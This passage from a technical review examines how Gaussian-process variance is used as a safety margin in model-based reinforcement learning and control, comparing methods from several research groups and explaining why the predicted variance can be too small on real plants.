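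But the plant's function is fixed. If the algae grow faster than the model predicts at one concentration, they will also grow faster than predicted at a similar concentration the next day. Independent draws turn this persistent error into noise, which partly averages out. The table shows the resulting standard deviation after six steps in a linear system that multiplies deviations by $L$ at each step. The one-step model error has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the states along the trajectory are close enough together, relative to the length scale, that the true error is practically the same at every step.

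| $L$ | Same error at every step | Independent draw at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.7σ | 1.9σ |
| 1.0 | 6.0σ | 2.4σ |
| 1.2 | 9.9σ | 4.2σ |
| 1.5 | 20.8σ | 10.1σ |

In the row with $L = 1$, suppose a limit lies three standard deviations away, with the standard deviation calculated from independent draws. Under independent draws, the probability of violating that limit at the sixth step is about 0.13%. The correct probability is 11%.

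A rollout can keep the error persistent by following one function throughout. A program can't store a complete random function, but it needs the function's values only at the inputs the rollout visits. It draws the first value from the GP, adds it to the data as an exact observation, recalculates the posterior, and draws the next value from that. Vignola and colleagues cite a proof that this procedure is equivalent to drawing all the values together from the GP.

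The earlier example with one observation of 1 at input 0 shows the difference. At input 0.5, the GP has a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.48. Suppose a rollout draws 1.35 there and then moves to input 0.6. An independent draw at 0.6 would come from a Gaussian with mean 0.83 and standard deviation 0.56, regardless of the first draw. Adding the first draw to the data changes the mean to 1.38 and the standard deviation to 0.05.

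The lutein rollouts used this approach. It is right for uncertainty about a fixed function, but adding a sampled transition as an exact observation assumes the transition contains no process noise. If the real system is noisy, the program should draw the function's value, store it, and only then add fresh noise to the state. Storing the noisy state instead would make a random disturbance part of the function, and the disturbance would recur each time the rollout returned to the same state. Leaving the noise out altogether makes the spread too small.

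Consistent sampling also gets slower as the data grow, so programs often use approximate functions that they can evaluate anywhere. Prajapat and colleagues point out that a finite number of sampled rollouts covers only part of the region the plant could reach, so a guarantee needs a further argument.

### Outer bounds and a way back

Koller and colleagues compute an ellipsoid at each step that must contain the plant's state. The first version of their method, presented in a 2018 conference paper, did not include reinforcement learning. They assume a deterministic plant, $f = h + g$, where $h$ is a known model and a GP learns its error $g$. From each ellipsoid, they compute a new one that encloses every state the plant could reach next.

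To do so, it moves the old ellipsoid according to a linear approximation of $h$ and then enlarges the result in each component by

$$\beta\,\sigma(\bar z) + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\,l^2 + L_g\,l ,$$

where $\bar z$ is the centre of the old ellipsoid together with the planned input, and $l$ is the distance from the centre to the farthest point. The first term is the GP's error bound at the centre. The second allows for the curvature of $h$, with $L_{\nabla h}$ limiting how fast its slope changes. The last allows for changes in $g$ between the centre and the edge, at a rate of at most $L_g$. A larger ellipsoid therefore produces a larger enlargement at the next step, much as in the simple recursion.

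The bound also loosens because the enlargement is a box, which the method wraps in an ellipsoid before adding it. In a system with four state components, the smallest ellipsoid around a box extends twice as far as the box along each axis and has almost five times its volume. Koller and colleagues limit the growth by planning with feedback, which pulls deviating states back towards the centre. They also derive an alternative that linearises the GP's mean as well and needs slope limits only for functions that the engineer already has.

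Even so, the ellipsoids would become too large to be useful over a long run. The method avoids this by planning only a few steps ahead and requiring the last ellipsoid to lie inside a safe terminal set, a region from which a given backup controller can satisfy the constraints forever. At each time step, the controller searches for a plan that meets this requirement and whose ellipsoids all satisfy the constraints. It applies the first input, measures the new state, and plans again from there, which resets the accumulated error to zero. If it finds no new plan, it carries out the rest of the old one and then switches to the backup controller.

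Their theorem guarantees that this controller satisfies all the constraints at every time step, for as long as the plant runs, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Besides a deterministic plant, it assumes that

- the run starts in the safe set, and the backup controller works from there;
- $\beta$ is large enough for the GP's error bounds to hold at all the planned inputs;
- the slope limits are correct;
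- the controller knows the true state when it plans.

This joint guarantee covers an unlimited horizon, so it is stronger than the one sought in the lutein study. But it applies to a controller that, unlike a frozen policy, replans at every step and always has a stored way back to safety.

Koller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum. They started with 25 measurements from the safe set, then chose up to 300 more experiments for the information they would provide. When the plan had only one step, the controller could not go far from the safe set and soon stopped learning much. Four steps worked best, which is two fewer than the lutein batch has. With five, the last ellipsoid was so large at first that it was hard to fit into the safe set, which slowed exploration until the model improved. Koller and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 instead of calculating it, so a multiplier that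 satisfied the theorem would probably have made the useful horizon even shorter.

In their second test, a cart had to carry an upright pole along a rail and stop 0.4 units from the end. The table compares their controller, which planned its way back over two steps, with one that used approximate Gaussian predictions and chance constraints. Each row covers 48 runs per controller (eight episodes, repeated six times). The planning horizon is the number of steps over which each controller estimated its performance, and a lower cost is better.

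| Planning horizon | Failures, Gaussian predictions | Failures, ellipsoids | Cost, Gaussian predictions | Cost, ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The performance figures are for the last episode and exclude failed runs. Compared with its rival's successful runs, the safe controller performed only about 7% worse at the longest horizon but far worse at the shorter ones. It also needed the separate, approximate performance forecast, because it found no reasonable strategy when it planned with the ellipsoids alone.

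The comparison does not isolate the effect of the ellipsoids, because the competing method also lacked a terminal set and a backup controller. Koller and colleagues attribute its failures at horizon 5 to ignoring long-term consequences, and those at horizon 15 to having no backup controller when it found no plan. The 48 runs without a failure support a claim of at least 94% safe runs at 95% confidence. Koller and colleagues also designed the backup controllers from the true equations of motion, which gave their method help it would not get on a real plant.

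### Checking one step everywhere

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) avoids predicting trajectories by using a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. A typical example is a pendulum's energy, measured from its resting state. If one step of the plant lowers $v$ from every state in the region where $v$ is at most some level $c$, except the target, then a trajectory that starts in the region stays there and eventually reaches the target.

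Only the one-step decrease needs checking. Errors don't accumulate in this argument, because each step starts from the state where the plant actually is, and the check has covered every state in the region. With a GP model, the condition is

$$v(\mu(x,\pi(x))) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau .$$

The left side is the highest value that $v$ could take after the step, given the GP's error bound and a limit $L_v$ on the slope of $v$. A computer can check only finitely many states, so the last term requires an extra decrease to cover the states in between. Here $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest checked one, and $L_{\Delta v}$ combines the slope limits of the plant, the policy and $v$.

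If the condition holds at all the checked states in the region, the theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the real plant stays in the region forever under this policy. When the region also lies inside the safety limits, this guarantee is very close to the certificate defined at the start, because the policy is frozen, the permitted initial states are explicit, and the horizon is unlimited. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a deterministic plant, known slope limits, a suitable $v$, and a uniform error bound, which a limit on the RKHS norm can provide. With that norm limit, they also prove that their algorithm can collect data without leaving the safe region and will eventually enlarge the region about as far as the chosen $v$ allows.

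The condition can't hold very close to the target, where $v$ is nearly zero and any margin for error exceeds it. The method therefore has to start with a policy already known to work in a small region around the target. The number of grid points also grows quickly with the number of state components. If each component runs from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ is 0.01, measured as the sum of the distances in all components, an evenly spaced grid needs about 10,000 points for two components and 1.6 billion for four. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a grid that is finer only where necessary.

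Other obstacles are harder to remove. A policy may be safe even if it does not lower the $v$ the engineer chose. A batch process such as the lutein reactor has no resting state, because its biomass is supposed to grow until the end. Process noise with a Gaussian distribution has no upper limit, so it would eventually push the state out of any bounded region, which makes a guarantee for all time impossible.

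In the experiment, a neural network learned to balance a simulated pendulum. The initial model underestimated the pendulum's mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. But Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical $\beta$ too conservative and fixed it at 2. They acknowledge that the condition then holds with high probability only for each state separately, so the theorem did not cover the policy they trained.

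### Requiring safety under many sampled plants

Prajapat and colleagues attribute much of the conservatism of outer bounds to ignoring that the plant's function does not change, which is also the problem with independent draws. An ellipsoid allows for the worst error at every step, even if the plant would have to grow too fast at one step and too slowly at the next from the same state, which no single function can do. They therefore sample complete functions from the GP and require the controller to satisfy the constraints under every sampled function.

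This protects the real plant if at least one sampled function is close to it. They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ one of $N$ samples lies within $\epsilon$ of the plant's function at every input, provided that

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln\left(1-e^{-(C_D+\phi(\epsilon))}\right)} .$$

The number $e^{-\phi(\epsilon)}$ is the probability that a draw from the GP prior stays within $\epsilon$ of zero everywhere. The term $C_D$ accounts for the distance between the plant's function and the GP's mean, and the program calculates it from the data and a known bound $B$ on the RKHS norm. The theorem doesn't require the plant to be a random draw from the GP, whereas scenario methods, which also use sampling, assume that the plant and the samples come from the same distribution.

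The simple recursion then applies only to what the samples leave over. Around each sampled trajectory, the method places balls whose radius after $n$ steps is proportional to

$$(\epsilon+\bar w)\left(1+L+\dots+L^{n-1}\right),$$

where $\bar w$ is a known upper limit on the process noise. The real trajectory lies inside the union of these balls at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. If there is no noise and $\epsilon$ is a hundredth of the original one-step bound $b$, the radius for $L = 1.5$ after six steps is $0.2b$ instead of $20.8b$. Noise still grows at the worst-case rate.

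Whether a close sample exists does not depend on the planned inputs, so an optimiser can search through any number of plans without weakening the theorem's guarantee.

The number of samples required can be very large. Without data, $C_D$ is $B^2/2$ for one unknown component. For a norm of 10, as in the SafeOpt tests, the formula requires more than $10^{22}$ samples before $\phi$ is included. Data reduce $C_D$ by half the squared norm of the GP's mean, but other terms in the formula for $C_D$ increase it. A smaller $\epsilon$ also requires more samples. With a Matérn 5/2 kernel and five input dimensions, as in the lutein reactor, the published growth rate implies that halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the exponent by four, which turns 1,000 samples into $10^{12}$. Prajapat and colleagues illustrated their sets on a simulated car with 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples.

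They also build a controller that replans at each step and discards sampled functions inconsistent with the plant's observed behaviour. If an initial plan exists and a suitable terminal set is available for all the samples, the controller satisfies the joint chance constraint for all time with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Vignola and colleagues carry the idea over to reinforcement learning. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward on the GP's mean, subject to a limit on the expected total cost under each of $M$ sampled functions. They draw the functions from the prior and, as plant data arrive, clip them to the GP's error band. This can only bring them closer to the plant, as long as the band contains it. To cover the remaining gap $\zeta$ between the plant and the nearest sample, they lower the cost limit by

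$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state components, $T$ the horizon, $C_{\max}$ the highest possible cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the process noise. The noise must be Gaussian here, which the other methods in this section do not allow. It appears in the denominator because it blurs the difference between two similar plants, so more of it makes their expected costs harder to tell apart.

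By the theorem, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the algorithm tries has an expected total cost on the real plant below the limit. The theorem assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm and at least one policy that is safe, with a margin, under every function the prior band allows. Vignola and colleagues stress that the theorem does not limit the cost of individual trajectories.

An operator could still obtain a joint chance constraint from it by defining the cost as the number of steps with a violation. If the expected number of such steps is at most 0.001, then at most 0.1% of rollouts can contain one. But $\Delta_\zeta$ would have to be smaller than 0.001. With six steps, three state components and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, one of the sampled functions would have to match the plant to within $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ everywhere, which would take far more samples than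 is feasible.

The experiments used 30 samples. For a plant with two state components and $\delta = 0.05$, that could satisfy the theorem only if the norm were below about 1.5, even with $\phi = 0$. Vignola and colleagues say that the formula is a worst case and that far fewer samples were enough in practice. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, their algorithm stayed within the cost limit in every episode with all five random seeds. A version that applied the limit only to the GP's mean exceeded it on both tasks, so allowing for uncertainty mattered.

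However, these main experiments drew each transition independently, a scheme the theorem does not cover. A separate experiment compared this scheme with two that used consistent functions. Independent draws and functions drawn from the prior caused no violations. Drawing a new function from the posterior in each episode caused small violations on the cart task, and the reported averages and standard deviations suggest they could have come from just one of the five seeds. Rewards were similar across all three schemes. Consistent functions therefore showed no visible benefit on these tasks, though five seeds per scheme are only enough to detect a large difference.

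Vignola and colleagues also ran their algorithm on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around an obstacle. They first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but suboptimal policy, then let the algorithm learn for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. The average cost stayed within the limit, which allowed light contact with the obstacle, and the reward improved. The car's inputs had 45 dimensions, too many for a GP, so they used five neural networks instead. The GP theorems do not apply to that version.

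## How have other variance-based safety methods done in tests?

A test of a safety margin can count constraint violations or measure coverage, the share of real outcomes that fall inside the predicted range. The two can give different results. Suppose a model predicts a reactor temperature of 60°C with a standard deviation of 1°C, the real temperature is 75°C, and the limit is 100°C. The prediction is wrong by 15 standard deviations, but the temperature is still within the limit. A controller with a badly wrong model can still avoid violations if it stays far from its limits or its task never takes it near them.

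For one fixed policy on one plant, a violation count is the more direct evidence because it measures what the operator cares about. But most of the methods below change the policy as they learn and use the variance to judge which new policies or actions are safe. An absence of violations under past policies doesn't show that the variance will be accurate for the next one. Checking its accuracy requires comparing the model's predictions with what the plant did.

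### Checking each policy before it runs

Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, estimate the risk of every new policy on a GP before they let it act on the plant. Their algorithm, SafePen, builds on PILCO, a 2011 method that fits a GP to the dynamics and calculates how the predicted reward changes with each parameter of the policy. SafePen predicts a run by moment matching, which gives a Gaussian for the state at each step. It then multiplies the probabilities $q_t$ of a safe state at each step to estimate the probability of a safe run:

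$$Q \approx \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t .$$

If $Q$ exceeds 0.9, the policy runs on the plant and the new data go into the GP. Otherwise the algorithm gives safety more weight in its objective and searches again. The method's margin is a 10% limit on the predicted risk of each run, with no $\beta$.

The estimate contains two errors with opposite effects. Moment matching treats the model's error as independent from step to step, which can make the predicted spread too small. Multiplying the per-step safety probabilities treats them as independent, so it counts a danger that lasts several steps more than once. If two cars have a 5% chance of meeting in a junction and would then stay there for three steps, the real risk is 5%, but the product gives 14%.

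In the first test, a simulated car had to cross a junction without being there at the same time as another car. The table compares SafePen with a version of PILCO that gives safety a fixed weight and runs every policy it finds. Each method had 48 training runs, with at most 15 simulator trials per run. A lower cost is better.

| Method | Trials | Collisions | Collision rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
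| SafePen | 526 | 30 | 5.7% | 8.89 |
| fixed weight 1 | 720 | 614 | 85% | 5.06 |
| fixed weight 10 | 720 | 32 | 4.4% | 9.87 |
| fixed weight 20 | 720 | 81 | 11% | 9.96 |

SafePen's collision rate is below its 10% limit, but its risk estimates could still be wrong, because the policies that passed the check may have had predicted risks well below 10%. If their average predicted risk was 1%, collisions were almost six times as frequent as predicted. Polymenakos and colleagues had a prediction for every policy but show the predicted probabilities for only two of the training runs.

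The fixed weight of 10, with no check, did slightly better on collisions than SafePen. SafePen's advantage is that the user doesn't have to find that weight, and finding it on a real plant would take many collisions.

Two further simulations gave mixed results. In the first, two rooms shared an air supply, and one had to warm from 15°C to 20°C while the other stayed below 20.5°C. SafePen kept to the limit in all 50 twelve-hour episodes. Plain PILCO, which does not account for the limit, broke it in 90% of episodes, with nearly the same temperature error. If the 50 SafePen episodes are treated as independent runs of one policy, they support a claim, at 95% confidence, that at least 94% of runs are safe.

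The other simulation used a swimming robot with limits on its joint angles. On average, one episode in ten contained a violation, which is the permitted rate. But there were at most 100 episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. The risk estimates could therefore be accurate or much too low.

### Overriding single actions

Other methods let the learned policy propose an action and replace it if the GP's prediction looks too risky. Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, measure danger with a safety index $\phi$. For a robot near an obstacle, the index rises as the distance shrinks and as the robot approaches faster, and the robot counts as safe while $\phi \le 0$. The safeguard calculates an upper bound on the index after the next step,

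$$U(x,u) = \phi(\mu(x,u)) + L_\phi\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u),$$

where $L_\phi$ limits how fast the index can change with the state. It then applies the action closest to the policy's choice for which $U$ is low enough.

A safeguard of this kind fails if no available action passes the check. Zhao and colleagues therefore collect the GP's data on a grid of states and choose $\phi$ so that a safe action provably exists in every state. The proof assumes a deterministic plant, noise-free data and known slope limits. Collecting the data also requires putting the plant into every part of its state space, including states near a collision, which is easy in a simulator but may be dangerous on a real machine.

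They tested the theory on a simulated two-joint arm beside a wall, using 2,516 data points and a $\beta$ calculated for 99% confidence from the 2019 uniform error bound of Lederer and colleagues. They plotted the true index against its upper bound over two runs and report that the bound held. This measures coverage one step ahead and in one direction. The test was also small. Neither joint could move by more than about 11 degrees, because the simulation lasted 2,000 one-millisecond steps and the joints could turn at no more than 0.1 radians per second.

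The "almost zero" violations in the paper's abstract come from a larger test in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to reach goals or push a box while avoiding circular hazards. Exact GPs were too slow for these tasks, so Zhao and colleagues used a neural-network approximation they call a deep GP. They state that the theoretical guarantee does not hold for this approximation. Their table of settings lists no $\beta$ for this test.

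The tests measured violations by how deep the robot went into a hazard, summed over training. Averaged over five random seeds, the safeguard reduced this total to 1.0% of unprotected PPO's in one goal task and 0.06% in one push task. The robot kept 94% and 88% of PPO's reward, respectively. The total doesn't show how many episodes contained a violation. It also excludes violations during data collection, when an unprotected PPO agent took the million steps used to train the model.

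*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that predicts more than one step ahead. The shield has a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the plant never leaves while the backup is in control. Before each action, it uses moment matching to predict the states that would follow if the learned policy acted once and the backup then took over for $N$ steps. It allows the action if every predicted state satisfies the constraints with a margin of 3.82 standard deviations and the last one lies inside the invariant set, and otherwise the backup acts.

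This resembles the return to a terminal set in the work of Koller and colleagues, but with approximate Gaussian predictions instead of outer bounds. The proof allows each decision a failure probability of $\epsilon_t$ and adds these up over the episode. With $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$ and 200 steps, the probability of a safe episode is at least 98%. (The results table gives $\epsilon_t$ as 0.00001, but its printed bounds match 0.0001.)

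The theorem assumes that the GP is well calibrated (its error bounds hold with probability $1-\delta$) and that the predicted distributions are practically Gaussian. The 98% leaves out $\delta$, so it is conditional on the GP's error bounds holding. The proof also wrongly uses the probability that one predicted band holds as the probability that all $N$ of them hold together. By Boole's inequality, the allowed risk per decision should be $N$ times as large. With the default of 20 recovery steps, the total risk over an episode is then $200 \times 20 \times 0.0001 = 0.4$, and the bound falls from 98% to 60%.

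At the end of training, the shielded policies had an observed safety probability of 1.000 on all ten simulated tasks, with five training runs per task. The stated lower bounds ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the violations early in training to GPs that were not yet calibrated. The theorem doesn't apply in that phase, but that is when the operator of a real plant most needs the margin, because they know the least about the plant.

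The perfect safety record on the Hopper task provides little evidence about the variance. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state components. Its invariant set was so small that the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The backup controller, which Goodall and Belardinelli had designed from the simulator's own dynamics, kept the robot upright, which earned 1,000 points.

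The assumption of Gaussian predictions was tested by drawing 5,000 simulated trajectories from the GP and checking the shape of the distribution at each step. For the pole on a cart, most steps passed. For the first obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of 21 steps failed, including all of the last nine. The departures from a Gaussian were small, and a sample of 5,000 can detect small ones, but they may still matter because a margin of 3.82 standard deviations depends on the far tails. The test also compares the GP only with an approximation of itself, so it doesn't check whether either matches the real system.

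None of the baselines combined the same backup controller with the GP's mean alone. That comparison would have shown how many violations the variance prevented.

### No violations with 37% coverage

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports both violations and coverage. The controller is given a linear approximation of the plant and learns the rest with a GP. At each step, it looks for actions that would decrease a Lyapunov function even if the GP were wrong by $\beta$ standard deviations, and picks the one closest to a standard linear controller's action. If no action meets this condition, the controller may relax it at a penalty. The paper's theorem covers only the steps where the controller doesn't relax the condition.

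The first plant was a simulated system with two state components and a quadratic term that the linear model lacks. The controller explored it in 12 iterations with a margin of $\beta = 2.54$ standard deviations and never violated a constraint. But in the first three iterations, the GP's nominal 95% intervals contained the true function at only 37% of the test points. The average predicted standard deviation was 0.18, which gives a margin of about 0.46, while the typical error was 1.11.

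The plant may have stayed safe because the controller kept to states where the GP was accurate. The predicted standard deviations at its chosen targets were far below the average over the test points. The Lyapunov condition also adds caution by guarding against the worst error at every step. But the safe region calculated in those iterations relied on error bounds that were false over much of the state space, which counting violations alone would not have revealed. Coverage was 100% from the fourth iteration on, with more data in the model.

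In a separate comparison, Tonini and colleagues fitted GPs with different kernels to the same data. The table gives the typical prediction error and the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the two-component system and for the middle tank of a simulated three-tank water process.

| Kernel | Two-component system: error | Coverage | Middle tank: error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| squared-exponential | 0.23 | 34.0% | 0.77 | 54.3% |
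| Matérn 5/2 | 0.38 | 74.5% | 0.38 | 93.6% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 0.84 | 27.0% | 0.40 | 99.9% |
| quadratic polynomial | 0.00 | 100% | 0.86 | 81.5% |

The quadratic kernel was perfect on the first system because the missing term is quadratic. An engineer who didn't know this and chose among the other three kernels by accuracy would have picked the squared-exponential, whose intervals missed the true value two-thirds of the time. The Matérn 3/2 kernel had the worst coverage on one system and the best on the other, so good coverage in one application doesn't justify trusting the same kernel in another.

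Speeding up the GP can also greatly reduce its coverage. Sparse GPs replace the full data set with a small number of representative points. In one comparison on the two-component system, the exact GP had 90% coverage, while sparse GPs with 20 to 40 representative points had between 5% and 15%.

On the three tanks, the controller used $\beta = 2.80$ and kept all the water levels between 45% and 87% for about 2,000 seconds, over five iterations. In the comparison run without the safety layer, the level fell to 44.8%, just below the lower limit, when the target was 45.2%. A small constant margin might have prevented this as well as the safety layer did.

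Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers single steps, not the risk that accumulates over a trajectory. They also warn that an underestimated variance makes the safe region too large, and recommend regular coverage checks. All their coverage figures are for individual test points, so the figures don't show how often a whole run stays inside the intervals.

### Tests on hardware

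Real machines have friction, delays and wear that a simulator may leave out, so hardware tests are the best evidence about mismatch between the model and the real system. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used a version of SafeOpt to tune the flight controller of a real quadrotor. Their GP predicts a score for each flight from the controller parameters, with a safety margin of two standard deviations. It doesn't model how the quadrotor moves.

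Berkenkamp and colleagues report that the algorithm found good parameters for a quadrotor without a failure during the experiments. The lack of failures is only weak evidence that the multiplier $\beta = 2$ was large enough. When Fiedler and colleagues simulated SafeOpt with the same $\beta$, most runs had no safety violations even on the function that produced the most, so success on one quadrotor doesn't show whether the margin is sound.

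Tuning from flight scores also avoids the sim-to-real problem. The data come from the real machine, each flight tests the complete controller, and no prediction has to hold over many steps. Tokmak and colleagues' 30 safe experiments on a real pendulum in 2025 had the same advantages. Neither result is much evidence about a GP model of the dynamics.

Such a model does appear in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017). Its controller re-plans at every step and tightens each limit by a multiple of the predicted standard deviation. The paper tests it on a simulated underwater vehicle and on real miniature race cars. (Another paper on miniature race cars, *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (2017), evaluated its controller only in simulation.)

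The underwater vehicle had to change its pitch angle without falling too far below the target. The GP controller kept a safety margin of two standard deviations, which under a Gaussian distribution allows a 2.28% chance of violating each constraint at each step. It did better than a linear predictive controller, which broke the pitch limit during both changes of target. But the linear controller lacked the GP's mean as well as its variance, so the improvement could have come from better predictions of the vehicle's motion rather than from the margin.

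The race cars needed further approximations because their model is more complex and the controller has only milliseconds to plan. As a result, the theory behind the margin applies less closely to the hardware test. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* presents the race cars as a demonstration that the method's benefits carry over to a demanding real application, and the quadrotor paper emphasises the absence of failures. Neither paper's main hardware result is how often measured errors fell inside the predicted intervals.

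### Coverage of whole trajectories

Together, these tests give good reason to expect far fewer violations from a controller with a GP-based safety check than from one that only maximises reward. They don't show how much of the difference is due to the variance, because the methods had other sources of caution, such as a backup controller, a Lyapunov condition or a penalty, and no comparison replaced the variance with a constant margin of the same average size.

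Of the four simulation studies, only the one by Tonini and colleagues gives coverage rates for the plant, and these are calculated over individual points. Zhao and colleagues compared a one-step bound with the truth along two short runs. None of the four reports the share of whole trajectories that stayed inside their predicted range. The band comparison in the lutein study came closer to doing this, but it too was made separately at each time step.

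Such a count could sometimes come from experiments already run. SafePen predicted a complete trajectory, with a standard deviation at every step, before each of its 526 trials at the junction. Comparing each prediction with the trial that followed would have given a trajectory coverage rate. It would also have shown whether the collisions happened in runs the model predicted badly or in runs whose risk it estimated correctly.

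## What makes the variance too small on the real system?

The formula for the posterior variance assumes that all the data come from one fixed function of the model's inputs, that the kernel describes how quickly this function varies, and that the noise is independent between measurements and equally strong everywhere. Any of these assumptions can be false on a real plant, and the variance does not increase when they are, because it depends only on the inputs at which the data were collected.

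### A length scale that is too long

The length scale determines how far from an observation the GP's posterior variance stays small. In the one-observation example, the standard deviation at input 0.5 is 0.48 with a length scale of 1, 0.26 with a length scale of 2, and 0.16 with a length scale of 4. If the plant's true length scale is 1, the interval computed with a length scale of 4 is a third as wide as it should be.

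Fitting the length scale by marginal likelihood can easily make it too long. With few data, short and long length scales often explain the observations about equally well, so the likelihood has no clear peak. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* warns that the true length scales may then be shorter than the fitted ones.

Averaging over all plausible hyperparameters, instead of choosing one set, only partly corrects the variance. On the robot-arm data, an ordinary GP's band missed 98% of the test outputs, and a GP that averaged over hyperparameters still missed 76%. More data hardly helped the ordinary GP, which still missed 97% when the training set grew from 850 points to 10,000.

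### When do credible intervals cover a fixed function?

Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, asked how often a 95% credible set contains the true function if that function is fixed and only the data vary. They studied a close approximation of a GP with a squared-exponential kernel. It represents a function as a sum of waves with increasing frequency, and the prior gives the coefficient of wave $i$ a variance of

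$$\frac{1}{a}\,e^{-i/a},$$

where a larger $a$ corresponds to a shorter length scale. They chose $a$ in the usual way, by maximising the marginal likelihood.

The credible set's coverage provably tends to zero as data accumulate if the true function is self-similar, meaning its squared coefficients shrink roughly like a power of $i$. This holds even if the user widens the set by any factor that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations.

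The variance is too small because the prior standard deviations of the coefficients shrink exponentially in $i$. With $a = 5$, the prior standard deviation of the 100th coefficient is 0.00002. If the true coefficients shrink like $i^{-3/2}$, that coefficient is about 0.001, which is fifty times the prior standard deviation. The noise in the data is usually much larger than either number, so the data can't correct the prior, and the posterior for the coefficient stays concentrated near zero. The coefficients of a plant with a kink also shrink only like a power of $i$.

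For analytic functions, which are extremely smooth, Hadji and Szabó proved that coverage tends to one if the user widens the set by a large enough constant. Good coverage is also possible for rougher functions if the user knows their smoothness and sets $a$ accordingly. But no method, Bayesian or otherwise, can produce sets that are as small as possible for every degree of smoothness and still cover every function, so the user has to rule out some functions by assumption.

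Hadji and Szábo proposed two fixes, each with a proof for a large class of functions. The user can widen the credible set by a factor proportional to $\log n$, or multiply the fitted $a$ by $\log n$, which shortens the length scale. The proofs require a further constant of unknown size, so the user can't calculate a safety margin from them.

They also tested ordinary GP regression on a function with a sharp peak, using 100 simulated data sets for each sample size. The table shows how often the nominal 95% interval contained the function at the peak and at a nearby point.

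| Interval | Nearby point, n = 100 | Nearby point, n = 1,000 | Peak, n = 100 | Peak, n = 1,000 | Average width, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 84% | 57% | 1% | 0% | 0.18 |
| widened by log n | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 1.25 |
| shorter length scale | 98% | 97% | 35% | 50% | 0.43 |

At a third point, further away, the standard interval had 92% to 98% coverage. Average coverage over many inputs could therefore look acceptable even though the interval at the peak almost never contains the true value. If the function were a temperature, the peak would be the point most likely to exceed a limit, and a model that smooths too much would underestimate the temperature there. The only repair that worked at the peak made the intervals seven times as wide.

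### A missing input

Suppose a reactor takes its cooling water from one of two sources, and nobody recorded which. In a certain state, the temperature rises by 1°C in the next step with the colder source and by 3°C with the warmer one. After 400 observations, half from each source, a GP without the source as an input predicts a rise of 2°C, with a latent standard deviation of 0.05°C. The actual rise always differs from this prediction by 1°C, or 20 standard deviations.

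*Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) describes the general case, in which the standard posterior settles on a single compromise function as data accumulate, even if no single function fits the data well.

The fitted noise can cover the model's error in one step but not the error that builds up over a run. The GP treats the scatter as noise with a standard deviation of 1°C, so its full predictive interval for one step, from about 0 to 4°C, contains both outcomes. But the source may stay the same for a whole run. If earlier errors persist unchanged, the temperature after six steps is 6°C above or below the prediction. If the noise were independent from step to step, the standard deviation would be only 2.4°C, and a margin of two standard deviations would be 4.9°C, which is too small for every run with the warmer source.

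Lau and colleagues propose a posterior that scores the combined prediction of a whole distribution of functions, whereas standard Bayesian inference scores each function separately by how well it explains the data. In this example, their posterior could give half of the probability to each source. On synthetic and real data, they report better calibrated predictions than a standard GP when the model's assumptions are wrong. However, the method scores the prediction for each observation separately, so it can show that two functions exist but not whether each one lasts for a step or for a whole run, which makes a large difference to the risk.

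### A plant that has changed

Suppose a plant's response to its control has fallen by 10% since engineers gathered the data, perhaps because deposits have built up in a cooling pipe. A control of $u$ used to lower the temperature by $u$°C and now lowers it by $0.9u$°C. The engineers have 100 old observations at $u = 1$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.1°C, so the GP predicts a drop of 1.00°C with a latent standard deviation of 0.01°C.

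The actual drop is 0.90°C, so the prediction is off by ten standard deviations. A margin of three standard deviations would cover less than a third of the error. Another 300 old observations would halve the standard deviation, so the same error would equal twenty standard deviations.

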